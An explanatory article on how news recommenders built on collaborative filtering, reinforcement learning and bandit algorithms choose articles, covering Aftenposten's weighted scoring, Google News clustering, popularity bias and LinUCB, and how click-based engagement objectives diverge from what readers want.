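# How engagement objectives fail in news recommenders built on collaborative filtering and reinforcement learning

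## What a news recommender does and what it is told to maximise

A news recommender is software that chooses which articles a reader sees on a website or in an app, and in what order. By 2007, Google News was choosing stories based on other readers' clicks. Traditional newspapers and public broadcasters adopted the technology more slowly, and they often reserve part of the front page for their editors to fill. Social media feeds, which mix news with other posts, use much the same technology.

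The two most important machine learning methods here are collaborative filtering and reinforcement learning (RL). Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the recorded behaviour of people with similar histories. If readers who followed a court case went on to an article about sentencing, that article moves up the page for the next person who follows the case. RL learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward, both immediate and later. In news, both methods usually learn from engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, reading time, comments, shares and return visits. These signals don't directly measure whether an article left someone better informed.

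### From opening the app to retraining

When a subscriber opens a newspaper's app, the platform first narrows its stock of articles to a small set of candidates. The recommender scores each candidate against the reader's inferred interests, and the platform displays the highest scorers. The platform then logs what the reader does with them and uses the log to update the reader's profile for the next visit. *Personalized News Recommendation*, a survey of the field by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), describes this cycle as the typical workflow. Narrowing the articles first saves time. On large social platforms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a fast, rough method picks a few hundred candidates, and the slower prediction of engagement runs only on those.

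The Norwegian daily Aftenposten offers an unusually well documented case, which Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, describe from the inside. Editors place the first four articles on the front page by hand, and three or four more further down. Software fills most of the rest, but only from a pool that editors have approved. Each article in the pool gets a score from 0 to 100 for popularity (recent clicks), for recency, and for past performance on the front page. Performance here means click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the article appeared on a screen. The recency score also contains a judgement: when journalists publish an article they give it a number for its news value, and a higher number lifts the score. For paying subscribers the newspaper added a fourth score, personal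 relevance, which comes from collaborative filtering. The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.40 × popularity + 0.20 × recency + 0.20 × past CTR + 0.20 × personal relevance

In an invented example, a report on a planning dispute scores 30 for popularity, 90 for recency, 40 for past CTR and 80 for relevance to this particular reader. A celebrity story scores 80, 50, 50 and 5 on the same measures. The planning dispute ranks first, with a weighted total of 54 to 53. Under the newspaper's older formula, which had no personal score and weighted the other three at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the celebrity story would have ranked first by 65 to 47.5.

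Every three hours, the collaborative filtering model retrains on the last 21 days of subscribers' behaviour, leaving out articles with fewer than 100 clicks. During a trial of the new formula, the newspaper logged which articles appeared on the screen, which ones readers opened, how far they scrolled and how long they stayed. A team of newsroom, product and data staff chose the weights by judgement. Even in this cautious design, 80 per cent of the score comes from clicks of one kind or another. The journalists' estimate of importance and the time of publication make up the other 20 per cent.

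In RL, the policy is the rule a recommender uses to choose articles based on the information it has. At Aftenposten, that would be the formula and the sorting that follows it. The reward is the number the recommender receives after a choice, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The objective is the quantity a system is built to maximise, which in RL is the sum of the rewards.

Social platforms follow the same steps with less editorial control. X released the code behind its For You feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the documentation for a May update, X (2026) describes a model that estimates how likely a user is to take each of fifteen actions on a candidate post, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering, blocking the writer and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for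 actions such as blocking, and adds up the results. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and muted accounts, and a further adjustment stops one writer from filling the feed. The published formula includes nothing equivalent to Aftenposten's news value.

### How news differs from films and shopping

News articles go out of date before a recommender can collect as much data on them as it could on a film, which thousands of people may watch over the course of a year. Most interactions in a large dataset from Microsoft News fall within 48 hours of an article's publication, according to *Kairos* (2026), a paper on recommending articles that have little or no click history. New articles also arrive constantly. The New York Times publishes more than 300 a day, according to *News Session-Based Recommendations using Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Engineers call the lack of history the cold-start problem,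 and newspapers face it all day, rather than just when a new product arrives, as a shop does.

This is a problem for collaborative filtering, which needs clicks on an article before it can predict who else might like it. By the time the clicks have come in, the article may be stale. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020), a study at the Dutch newspaper FD, concludes that collaborative filtering is not the method of choice for news and instead uses methods that match the content of articles to the reader. *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection. Aftenposten's experience suggests that the objection applies mainly to collaborative filtering used alone. The newspaper used it as one fifth of a score, with frequent retraining and a recency term to promote fresh articles, and it worked well enough to be kept after the trial. Many current systems also learn from both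 the text of articles and readers' behaviour.

The cold-start problem also applies to readers, because many news sites have readers who are anonymous or have not logged in, as *Contextual Hybrid Session-based News Recommendation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) points out. Aftenposten limited personalisation to subscribers because it expected to have enough history only for them. Tastes in news also change faster than tastes in entertainment. For example, someone with no previous interest in earthquakes may want to read about them on the day one happens.

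Netflix began by predicting how many stars a viewer would give a film, a rating that recorded the viewer's opinion. News readers hardly ever rate anything, so publishers have to work with records of their visits. The dataset that Kruse and colleagues released contains 38 million such records from 1.1 million readers of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet over six weeks in 2023. It includes the articles on the screen, the ones clicked, the time spent, the scroll depth and the type of device. A 2024 contest asked teams to rank these articles by the likelihood of a click. The winning team's best model scored 88.6 on a scale where random ordering scores about 50 and 100 means placing every clicked article above every unclicked one. Clicks are therefore quite predictable, but the contest's scores did not measure whether readers were glad they had clicked.

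The last difference is that a news article can matter a great deal to people who would scroll past it, such as one about a change to voting rules or a contaminated water supply. Someone who dislikes thrillers loses nothing if none are recommended. This is why Kruse and colleagues describe large-scale recommendation as an editorial function that can alter what a newspaper is. Holzleitner and colleagues also warn that giving the personal score more weight could cause readers to miss important recent news outside their habits. The newspaper capped that score at 20 per cent of the total.

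### What the operator wants, what readers want and what the log records

Operators of news recommenders want revenue and loyal readers, and some have other aims too. Aftenposten's stated aim is to strengthen democracy and free speech through trustworthy journalism, but it also needs subscribers. These goals can conflict within a company. A paywall brings in money but keeps people from reading the journalism, and journalists, sales staff and data scientists each track different metrics.

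Readers want to be informed and entertained, in proportions that vary by person and time of day. Their clicks are weak evidence of either. Wu and colleagues warn that clicks are very noisy and may not indicate interest at all.

News recommenders rely on engagement because they can measure it. Nobody can trace a subscription renewed in March to the third article on the screen one Tuesday in January, so renewals do not help a system choose which article to put third. But it can record within seconds whether the reader clicked on each article displayed. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal. Apps could ask people after every item whether they liked it, but a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, on the design of social feeds, reports no platform that does so.

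Using engagement as a proxy assumes that engaged readers come back and bring in money, and that engagement tracks what readers themselves want from the news. The first assumption is a business hypothesis that a company can test, but it can do well for years without ever testing the second.

Even CTR, the simplest proxy, can be hard to interpret. Aftenposten randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to its new formula or its old one for 34 days. The new formula raised CTR by 14.6 per cent, mostly because readers scrolled past 11.7 per cent fewer articles. Clicks per reader rose by only 1.2 per cent. Holzleitner and colleagues take this as a sign that people found something worth reading with less effort. That is plausible, and they found no sign that the articles people opened were less relevant. But CTR also rises when a reader leaves after a shorter scroll, having seen less of the day's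 news.

Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has looked for better proxies by studying which behaviours precede a return to regular use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) examined people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them returned to regular use, defined as at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. Frequent clicking, the most commonly used proxy, seemed a good sign at first, but it was negatively associated with return once the researchers divided clicks by the number of items shown and compared the result with each person's own norm. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth remained good signs. The study is observational and covers images rather than news.

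A gap between the proxy and the goal can do damage in four ways. The most obvious is that the system rewards the wrong articles. If only clicks count, an article whose headline draws a click gets the same reward whether or not it disappoints the reader.

Readers can click only on what they have seen, so a recommender learns from data that its own earlier choices shaped. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a defining feature of RL, in which each version of a policy reflects the data that past versions collected.

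The reader may also change. If a series of articles narrows a person's tastes or makes them use the app more, and engagement rises as a result, the change increases the reward of a system that counts later engagement, whether or not any engineer intended it.

Publishers also watch engagement numbers. Lambert and colleagues give the example of a news recommender optimised for clicks that leads editors to write clickbait headlines, although its designers had treated the supply of articles as fixed.

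### Predicting the next click or planning ahead

The worry that a recommender will change its readers deserves more weight for some systems than for others. Many deployed recommenders are myopic, meaning they choose items only for the immediate reward. They predict what the reader will do with each item, sort the items by that prediction and retrain from time to time.

Suppose article A has a 10 per cent chance of a click, and readers who see it make an average of 0.2 further clicks that week. Article B has an 8 per cent chance of a click, but an average of 0.5 later clicks. A myopic system, which counts only the immediate click, shows A. An RL system that counts later clicks in full compares 0.30 expected clicks for A with 0.58 for B, and shows B. The reward for B is the same whether it is good reporting that brings people back or the start of a compulsive habit.

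A myopic system can also change what people read and come to like, but its objective does not reward these changes. Claims that a recommender is rewarded for changing its audience therefore need evidence about the objective as well as the audience.

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Pinterest, reports that web-scale recommenders commonly predict immediate feedback and that deployment of RL at this scale "remains scarce". It attributes this to the difficulty of exploring hundreds of millions of items and the cost and risk of rebuilding a working system. RL seems useful despite being rare, since the paper's RL policy raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.8 per cent in a live test. X's published formula is also myopic, because every term in it is the probability of an action on the post being scored. In news, Wu and colleagues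 count only a few methods that use RL for ranking. The best known is DRN (2018), which gives some credit for readers who come back to the app.

The line between long-horizon RL and other methods is not sharp. Spotify judges a podcast recommendation by how much the listener engages with the show over the following 60 days. Because waiting two months for results would make learning too slow, *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that forecasts the 60-day figure from the first days of listening and updates the forecast as more data arrives. Spotify now uses the idea in production. The method does not plan a sequence of recommendations for one listener, so it is not fully long-horizon RL, but its reward does include habits that the recommendation itself may have created. Pinterest's newer system, which runs on the home feed, in search and in notifications,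 credits a recommendation with the saves and downloads that follow later in the same session. Wang and colleagues describe a general movement from short-term signals towards retention. They say they stopped short of requiring RL because it needs a lot of interaction data and has to choose among an enormous number of items, and because a reward designed for one part of a product may not suit another.

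## How collaborative filtering picks news from other readers' clicks

The 2007 version of Google News is an unusually well-documented example of collaborative filtering in news. The site gathered articles from more than 4,500 sources and grouped reports of the same event into a single story. Readers who signed in and let Google record their history saw three recommended stories just below the top stories. *Google News Personalization* (Das, Datar and colleagues, 2007) describes the software that chose them. The software used only records of who had clicked on what, not the text of the stories.

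Stories appeared and disappeared every few minutes, so a model more than a few hours old was of little use. The recommender also had only a few hundred milliseconds to respond each time someone opened the page, which was too little time to compare that reader with millions of others. Google's engineers instead scored every candidate story with three faster methods and added the scores together.

### Three ways to turn clicks into scores

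The first method, MinHash, groups readers whose click histories overlap. It measures overlap by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of stories that both readers clicked divided by the number that at least one of them clicked:

S(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose Anna clicked on stories about a court case, a strike and a flood, while Ben clicked on the strike, the flood and an election. They have two of the four stories in common, so their similarity is 0.5.

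MinHash avoids calculating this for every pair of readers. It shuffles the list of all stories and labels each reader with the first story on the shuffled list that they have clicked. Each of the four stories that Anna or Ben read is equally likely to come first. If it is the strike or the flood, they get the same label. If it is the court case or the election, their labels differ. The chance of a match is therefore two in four, the same as their similarity, and this holds for any pair of readers. (In practice, Google replaced the shuffle with a function that gives each story a random-looking number.)

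With a single label, readers who have little in common would often match by luck. Google therefore joined several labels into one key and put two readers in the same cluster only if the whole key matched. It then repeated the process with new shuffles, to give similar readers more chances to meet. With p labels in each key and q repetitions, the probability that two readers share at least one cluster is

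1 − (1 − S^p)^q

Google tried 2 to 4 labels per key (p) and 10 to 20 repetitions (q). With three labels and 15 repetitions, Anna and Ben match on any one key with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, and share at least one cluster with probability of about 0.87. For two readers with a similarity of 0.1, the probability of sharing a cluster is about 0.015. These probabilities depend heavily on the number of labels. With two labels, the less similar pair's probability of sharing a cluster would rise to about 0.14, and with four, Anna and Ben's would fall to about 0.62.

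Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (PLSI), the second method, assumes that there are hidden communities of like-minded readers and that each reader belongs to several of them in different degrees. The probability that reader u's next click falls on story s is

p(s | u) = Σ_z p(z | u) × p(s | z)

where p(z | u) is the degree to which the reader belongs to community z, and p(s | z) is the story's share of that community's clicks. Take a reader who is 70 per cent in a community that follows business and 30 per cent in one that follows football. If a story about the sale of a football club attracts 2 per cent of the first community's clicks and 5 per cent of the second's, its probability for this reader is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.029.

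The software learns these communities from clicks, without anyone defining them in advance. It starts with random numbers, estimates which community best accounts for each click, recalculates the memberships and shares from those estimates, and repeats. This was too slow to redo whenever a story appeared, so Google kept each reader's memberships from the last full run and updated only the stories' shares as clicks came in.

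Both methods produce clusters of readers, and the system scores a story by how much a reader's clusters have clicked on it:

score(u, s) ∝ Σ_c w(u, c) × Σ_{v in c} I(v, s)

Here c runs over the clusters that reader u belongs to, w(u, c) is how strongly u belongs to cluster c, and I(v, s) is 1 if member v clicked on story s and 0 otherwise. The live system also gave recent clicks more weight and divided each count by the cluster's total clicks. For a reader in two clusters of equal weight, a story that received 60 of one cluster's 2,000 recent clicks and 10 of the other's 1,000 would score 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 before rescaling.

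The third method counts covisitations, where the same person clicks on two stories within a few hours. If a reader has just opened a report on a trial, and a quarter of that report's covisitations involve an article about sentencing, the sentencing article's score rises by 0.25. The system adds up these shares over everything the reader has clicked on recently. Covisitation responds to the last few hours or days, while the clusters reflect several months of behaviour. Covisitation also works for new readers who are not yet in any cluster.

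After rescaling the three scores to run from 0 to 1, the system combined them in a weighted sum:

final score = w₁ × MinHash + w₂ × PLSI + w₃ × covisitation

### What Google's click tests measured

Das and colleagues compared the system with a list of the most popular recent stories. They merged the lists by taking one story from each in turn, and rotated which list went first because people click more on whatever is at the top. Then they counted the clicks on each list's stories. The experiment ran for five to six months on millions of readers. Two versions of the system, one with double weight on covisitation and the other with double weight on the clusters, each drew on average 38 per cent more clicks than the popularity list. The popularity list drew more clicks on days with a very popular celebrity story, such as the romance between Katie Holmes and Tom Cruise.

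The merged list is a fair way to compare what attracts clicks, since the same people see both sets of stories on the same page. But the 38 per cent only compares clicks on one set with clicks on the other. It doesn't mean that people clicked 38 per cent more on Google News as a whole, because a click on one set may replace a click on the other. The test also didn't measure what happened after the click.

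Google's system treated a click as a positive vote and no click as a zero. Das and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are noisier than star ratings and don't show what a reader dislikes. They argue in a footnote that mistaken clicks are less likely on Google News because readers see a clean summary of a story before opening it. They are more concerned that a summary may be so good that an interested reader learns everything from it and never clicks. The system would then record a zero, as it would for someone with no interest in the subject.

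*What clicks actually mean* (2018) observed and questioned 56 people as they browsed the news. It identified 30 distinct considerations behind clicking or not clicking, and concluded that not clicking does not measure a lack of interest.

Google's method of choosing the weights could not correct the problem. The engineers listed possible combinations of weights, ran a live experiment on each and kept the one that performed best, again judged by clicks. Clicks were the training data, the guide for tuning and the measure of success, so each stage would have favoured a vague headline if it attracted more clicks than an informative one.

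However, the click tests did show technical weaknesses. In a second live experiment, recommendations almost always got more clicks when either MinHash or PLSI was dropped than when both were used, although neither method was consistently better than the other.

### New articles, rare interests and false stories

Because collaborative filtering ignores an article's text, the same software works in any language and could work for music or video. It can also find connections that comparing words would miss, such as when readers interested in the trial also click on an article about prison overcrowding. Each click changes the counts immediately, so a story that attracts one group of readers can move up the page for similar readers within minutes. Das and colleagues concede, though, that recommending by content might have done equally well on Google News.

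The most serious weakness of collaborative filtering in news is the cold-start problem. Under Google's formulas, a story scores above zero for a reader only if someone in the reader's clusters has clicked on it, or if someone has read it together with a story in the reader's history. A story with no clicks scores zero for everyone, however important it is, so its first clicks have to come from elsewhere, such as the top stories or the category sections. According to *Kairos*, the wait for clicks favours popular articles over the rest. Later systems try to avoid the wait by using the article's text or bandit algorithms, which show new articles to some readers to find out who likes them.

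Readers with rare interests are also at a disadvantage, because Google deleted MinHash clusters with few members, which are the ones most likely to represent an unusual taste. These readers would still belong to larger clusters, perhaps because they clicked on a few major stories, and their recommendations would come from those clusters. Jaccard similarity also disadvantages people who read very little. Someone who has clicked on five stories has a similarity of only 0.05 to a reader who clicked on the same five and 95 others.

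The formulas don't account for whether a story is true, so a false report that a community clicks on heavily gets the same score as an accurate one with the same clicks. Google relied on its choice of sources to keep false stories out, and it made that choice before the recommender scored any articles. Matching articles by topic would not solve this either, since a false article about vaccines has much the same topic as a true one.

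### Why popular articles get more than their share

By 2010, engineers at Google had noticed that their system kept recommending entertainment news to people who never clicked on it. Entertainment was so popular that a reader's clusters always contained enough clicks on it to push it up the list. Jiahui Liu, Peter Dolan and Elin Rønby Pedersen addressed this in *Personalized News Recommendation Based on Click Behavior* (2010) by combining the collaborative score with a profile of each reader's interest in topics such as sport and business.

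The profile took account of what everyone else was reading. Someone who spends 40 per cent of their clicks on sport during a World Cup, when the whole country is doing the same, shows no special interest in sport. The same share in a quiet week is much stronger evidence of one. In live tests, the hybrid improved the recommendations, as measured by clicks, and increased traffic to the site.

This problem also affects newer methods, including matrix factorisation, which does not use explicit clusters. It gives every reader and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a reader's interest in an item, it multiplies their vectors number by number and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the numbers until items score highly for the readers who clicked on them.

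This can favour popular articles, most clearly when each vector contains only one number. A reader's score for an article is then the reader's number times the article's, so every reader with a positive number gets the articles in the same order. The order that best fits the clicks would be close to a popularity ranking. With longer vectors, the model can represent different tastes, but it still learns the common pattern first.

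Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, using data from Douban, a Chinese site where people review films and books. The most popular 20 per cent of items had 86.3 per cent of the recorded interactions. After training on this data, matrix factorisation gave those items more than 99.7 per cent of the places in its recommendations, and the top 0.6 per cent of items took more than 63 per cent. This amplification happens in one round of training and prediction, before the system retrains on clicks from its own recommendations.

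To find the cause, Lin and colleagues took each model's table of predicted scores for all readers and items and broke it down mathematically into separate patterns, ordered by strength:

Ŷ = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of a pattern, each p shows how strongly the pattern applies to each reader, and each q shows how strongly it applies to each item. In three models and three datasets, including one from the Brazilian news portal Globo, the strongest item pattern, q₁, was almost identical to the items' popularity, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 (two vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1). Short vectors have room for few other patterns, and training strengthens those slowly, so many are still too weak when training ends. In experiments on film ratings, shorter vectors raised the share of popular items in the recommendations, and longer training lowered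 it.

The theory behind this is less general than the measurements. Lin and colleagues prove that the strongest pattern must resemble popularity when popularity follows a power law, meaning that the g-th most popular item gets clicks in proportion to g^−α. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) extends the theorem to other distributions but notes that the resemblance may then be weak. A publisher would therefore need to check its own data before assuming the effect is as large as it was on Douban.

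Popularity bias hurts readers with rare interests most. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains why for a common training method, which teaches the model to score items a reader clicked above items they did not. Each click pulls the item's vector towards the reader's. A popular item has a large and varied audience, so these pulls add up to a strong pull towards the average reader. An item with a small audience moves less far, in a direction of its own.

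The result is what Liu and colleagues call a popularity direction. In a model trained on film ratings, an item's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity. If a reader mostly follows chess but has also clicked on a few of the biggest stories, the model moves that reader in this direction too. This raises the reader's scores for all popular items, including those unrelated to the stories they clicked.

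To correct the bias, Lin and colleagues penalize the strongest pattern during training, while Liu and colleagues adjust the readers' vectors afterwards, handling particular tastes and general popularity separately. Both report less bias and better recommendations on several standard datasets, so some of the excess popularity seems to come from a flaw in the method rather than from what people want. However, both corrections were tested on past data, and neither makes a popular story less relevant on a day when almost everyone wants to read it.

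### How newer systems keep or replace the idea

Neural networks have changed how news recommenders represent readers and articles, but many still depend on other people's clicks. In *Modeling Stage-wise Evolution of User Interests for News Recommendation*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a network that links each reader to every article they clicked on. The system updates each reader's vector using the vectors of those articles, and each article's vector using those of its readers. After a few rounds, information has passed between readers who clicked on the same articles, which is the principle behind Google's clusters. A language model produces each article's starting vector from its title, so even an article without clicks starts with some useful information. Other parts of the system track how each reader's interests change from one fortnight to the next.

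On three months of clicks from the Norwegian news dataset Adressa, the full system scored 79.9 on the scale where random ordering scores 50. The score fell to 50.0 without the part that learns from the whole network of clicks, and to around 50 when any of the other main parts was removed. Several established models did no better in the same test. The experiment shows that this design needs all of its main parts, but gives little evidence of how much collaborative filtering contributes elsewhere.

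X also retrieves posts much as matrix factorisation does. According to the documentation for *Phoenix*, the model that finds and ranks posts for X's feed, a neural network turns a user's history of engagement into a vector, and the system retrieves the posts whose vectors have the highest product with it. The model looks up learned vectors for users, posts and authors by their identifiers. X has since added components that analyse the content of posts, according to the May 2026 notes in its repository, *x algorithm* (2026).

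Microsoft has tried a method that relies less on similar readers. In *Learning User Interests via Reasoning and Distillation for Cross-Domain News Recommendation*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a language model to read a person's recent searches, web browsing and news clicks and write a list of news searches that might interest them. The system then matches articles to those searches by meaning rather than by click counts, so it can find an article that nobody has opened yet.

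Reinforcement learning rewards the language model for searches that find relevant articles, cover the person's main interests, are specific, differ from one another and follow the required format. The reward doesn't include clicks. When the researchers removed the reward for covering the person's main interests, the model drifted towards unrelated subjects, and the share of relevant articles found among the top ten fell from 27.1 to 11.5 per cent.

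In a seven-day live test, the new method raised the number of daily users by 0.95 per cent and CTR by 0.22 per cent. Among people with little news history, daily use rose by 4.38 per cent. This is a promising answer to the shortage of data on new readers, although a week is too short to show whether they stayed. Microsoft added the method alongside its existing ways of finding articles, so the test does not show that the method can replace collaborative filtering.

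A more radical replacement, generating the next headline with a language model, can bring the popularity problem back in a different form. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) trained such a model on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Given one article's title, the model writes the title of the article a reader might open next. Ishihara gave it 193,815 different titles and compared its answers with the articles that readers had most often opened next. Those articles had 101,026 different titles, but the model produced only 20,689. One answer, a garbled version of a popular headline, appeared 25,840 times, or about 13 per cent of the total.

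The model tended to reproduce a title more closely the more often that title had appeared as the second article in a session, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.33. Ishihara takes this as evidence that the model memorises popular headlines and repeats them in response to unrelated articles. The test probably exaggerates how much repetition would occur in use, because the model always gave its single most likely answer and could generate any title. A working system could restrict it to existing articles.

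Ishihara also trained a version on sessions in which no second title appeared more than once. It produced nearly twice as many different titles, but the number of exact matches with readers' most common choices fell from 2,461 to 81. This version had about a hundredth of the training data, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing popular repetitions and how much from learning from far fewer readers.

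## Bandits that learn by trying articles, and how they share data between readers

A recommender that always shows the article with the highest estimated CTR can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Suppose 8 per cent of readers would click on an article, but its first ten viewers all ignore it, which happens about 43 per cent of the time. The system now estimates the article's CTR at zero and ranks it below one with a steady 4 per cent. It never shows the better article again, so no click can correct the estimate. Extra traffic only produces more data on the weaker article. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, warn that such a system "will reinforce its own biased decisions".

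The remedy is exploration, showing articles whose appeal is uncertain to learn about them. Bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, decide how much to explore and when to rely on what they have learned. A contextual bandit also uses facts such as the reader's location and the article's topic. It chooses an article, receives a reward, usually for a click, and updates its estimates. It is a simple form of RL because it counts only this immediate reward.

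The simplest method, ε-greedy, shows a random article on a fixed share of visits (ε) and the highest-scoring article on the rest. Every article can be shown this way, but the random visits show articles that have already performed poorly as often as new ones. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods explore more selectively by adding a bonus to the score of any article that has little data.

### How the bonus works

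A basic version of the UCB score is

score = estimated CTR + α / √n

where n is the number of times the system has shown the article and α sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose α is 1. An established article with an estimated CTR of 5 per cent after 2,000 views has a bonus of 0.022 and a score of 0.072. A new article with an estimate of 3 per cent after 50 views has a bonus of 0.141 and a score of 0.171, so the system shows the new one.

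The bonus shrinks as views accumulate. If the new article's estimate stays at 3 per cent, its score falls to 0.101 after 200 views. At 558 views it drops just below the established article's 0.072, and the order reverses. The algorithm then alternates between the two for a while, because showing the established article shrinks that article's bonus too. However long this continues, the new article gets no more than about 2,500 views in total, since its score has by then fallen to 0.05. The 2,450 extra views produce about 49 fewer clicks than the established article would have. If the new article's true CTR were 8 per cent, the same views would bring its estimate close to that figure, and it would rank first because of its CTR rather than its bonus.

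If α were 0.1, the new article would start with a score of 0.044, below the established article's 0.052, and would never get another view. A bonus that is too small therefore brings back the original problem, while one that is too large wastes views on weak articles.

### LinUCB and its test on Yahoo's front page

The basic formula treats all readers alike. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced LinUCB, in which both the estimate and the bonus depend on who is reading. LinUCB describes each reader by a list of numbers, x. For every article a, it keeps a matrix A, which records what kinds of readers have seen the article, and a vector b, which records what kinds have clicked. A new article starts with the identity matrix I for A and zeros for b. Each visit then has four steps:

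1. For every available article, the algorithm estimates how strongly each reader characteristic predicts a click: θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ.
2. It calculates the article's score for this reader, which is the predicted CTR plus a bonus for uncertainty: scoreₐ = θₐᵀx + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x).
3. It shows the article with the highest score and observes the reward r.
4. It updates that article's records: Aₐ becomes Aₐ + xxᵀ, and bₐ becomes bₐ + rx.

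If x contained only the number 1, A would equal the number of views plus one, and the bonus would be α/√(n + 1), almost the same as in the basic formula. With more information in x, the bonus depends on how many similar readers have seen the article. Suppose x records only whether someone belongs to a sports group or a business group, and that 99 sports readers and no business readers have seen an article. The bonus is then 0.1α for the next sports reader and α for the first business reader. LinUCB can therefore still explore the article with business readers after it has a fairly precise estimate of the article's appeal to sports readers.

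Yahoo's front page highlighted one article, usually news, from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. Li and colleagues condensed what Yahoo knew about each visitor's age, sex, location and past behaviour into six numbers. Five measured how closely the visitor matched each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on recorded traffic. During a week in May 2009, Yahoo showed some visitors randomly chosen articles, which produced a log of about 36 million events. The researchers went through the log in order and had the algorithm choose an article for each visitor. If its choice matched the article the visitor had seen, they counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they skipped the event. With a pool of 20 articles, they would keep about one event in 20. Because Yahoo had chosen the articles at random,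 the kept events are a fair sample, and Li and colleagues prove that the resulting CTR is an unbiased estimate of what the algorithm would have achieved live.

The proof assumes that visits are independent, so the method cannot detect whether an article changes what a reader does on their next visit.

The researchers measured CTR separately on traffic where the algorithms explored and on traffic where they showed their current best guess. They also repeated the test with the algorithms learning from only 1 per cent of the data. The figures below are multiples of the CTR from choosing articles at random.

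| Method | Best guess, all data | While exploring, all data | Best guess, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, same for all readers | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| UCB, same for all readers | 1.59 | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| ε-greedy with reader information | 1.77 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| LinUCB | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| LinUCB with shared article information | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

In the study's headline result, LinUCB drew 12.5 per cent more clicks than a version of ε-greedy that had no reader information. Most of that gain came from personalisation, since LinUCB led by only about 1.5 per cent on best-guess traffic when ε-greedy had the same reader information. The uncertainty bonus made a much bigger difference during exploration, where LinUCB's CTR was 26 per cent higher than ε-greedy's because it wasted fewer views on poor articles.

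The version in the last row of the table also learns weights shared by all articles, based on combinations of reader and article characteristics. It can therefore use a click on one article to improve its predictions for similar articles, which helps most when data is scarce, as it often is on news sites.

Personalisation had a modest effect compared with learning which articles were popular. A policy that knew every article's overall CTR in advance and ignored differences between readers would have scored 1.615. LinUCB beat that score by about 11 per cent, but even the simplest bandit came close to that score.

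### Bandits that group readers or learn hidden tastes

LinUCB shares data between readers only through characteristics that its designers chose in advance. Several researchers have combined bandits with collaborative filtering, so the algorithm can find similar readers from their clicks while it explores.

Gentile, Li and Zappella (2014), in *Online Clustering of Bandits*, proposed a method called CLUB. It gives each reader a separate vector of estimated tastes, and begins by linking readers as though they might all be alike. To choose an article, it pools the clicks of everyone in the reader's cluster and applies a LinUCB-style score with an uncertainty bonus. After each visit it compares that reader's vector with those of the readers linked to it, and removes a link if

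distance between the two vectors > mᵢ + mⱼ

where m = α₂√[(1 + ln(1 + T)) / (1 + T)] is a margin of error for each reader, T is the number of times the system has served that reader, and α₂ is a setting. Readers who remain connected, directly or through others, form a cluster. With α₂ at 1, two readers whose vectors are 0.6 apart stay linked after 10 visits each, when their combined margin is 1.11. After 100 visits each, the margin is down to 0.47 and the link goes. Google's MinHash needed an overlap in clicks before it put two people together, whereas CLUB needs evidence of a difference before it separates them. New readers can therefore benefit from other people's clicks immediately.

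The theoretical gain from clustering can be large. Bandit researchers measure regret, the reward lost by not always making the best choice. If m equally large clusters were known in advance, the upper bound on regret over T visits would grow with √(mT), compared with √(nT) for n readers treated separately. For 10,000 readers in 25 clusters, the first bound is 20 times smaller. CLUB has to discover the clusters, so its guarantee is weaker, but in the long run its bound also depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of readers. The proof assumes that readers in a cluster have identical tastes that never change.

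On two sets of Yahoo news data, CLUB tended to get a higher CTR than either a single bandit for everyone or a separate bandit for each reader. But Gentile and colleagues used a profile of 136 yes-or-no characteristics in place of each reader's identity and dropped profiles that appeared fewer than 50 times, or 100 in the smaller set, so the test left out the rare visitors who should gain most from shared data. Separate bandits clearly beat CLUB on Delicious, a bookmarking service where people save very different pages, which suggests that pooling data hurts when people have less in common than the clusters imply.

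Two readers might both follow football but react in opposite ways to political commentary. *Collaborative Filtering Bandits* (Li, Karatzoglou and Gentile, 2015) introduces COFIBA, an algorithm developed from CLUB that allows different clusters of readers for different groups of articles. It puts two articles in the same group if they divide the audience in the same way. This is closer to full collaborative filtering because it learns similarities among both readers and articles from clicks.

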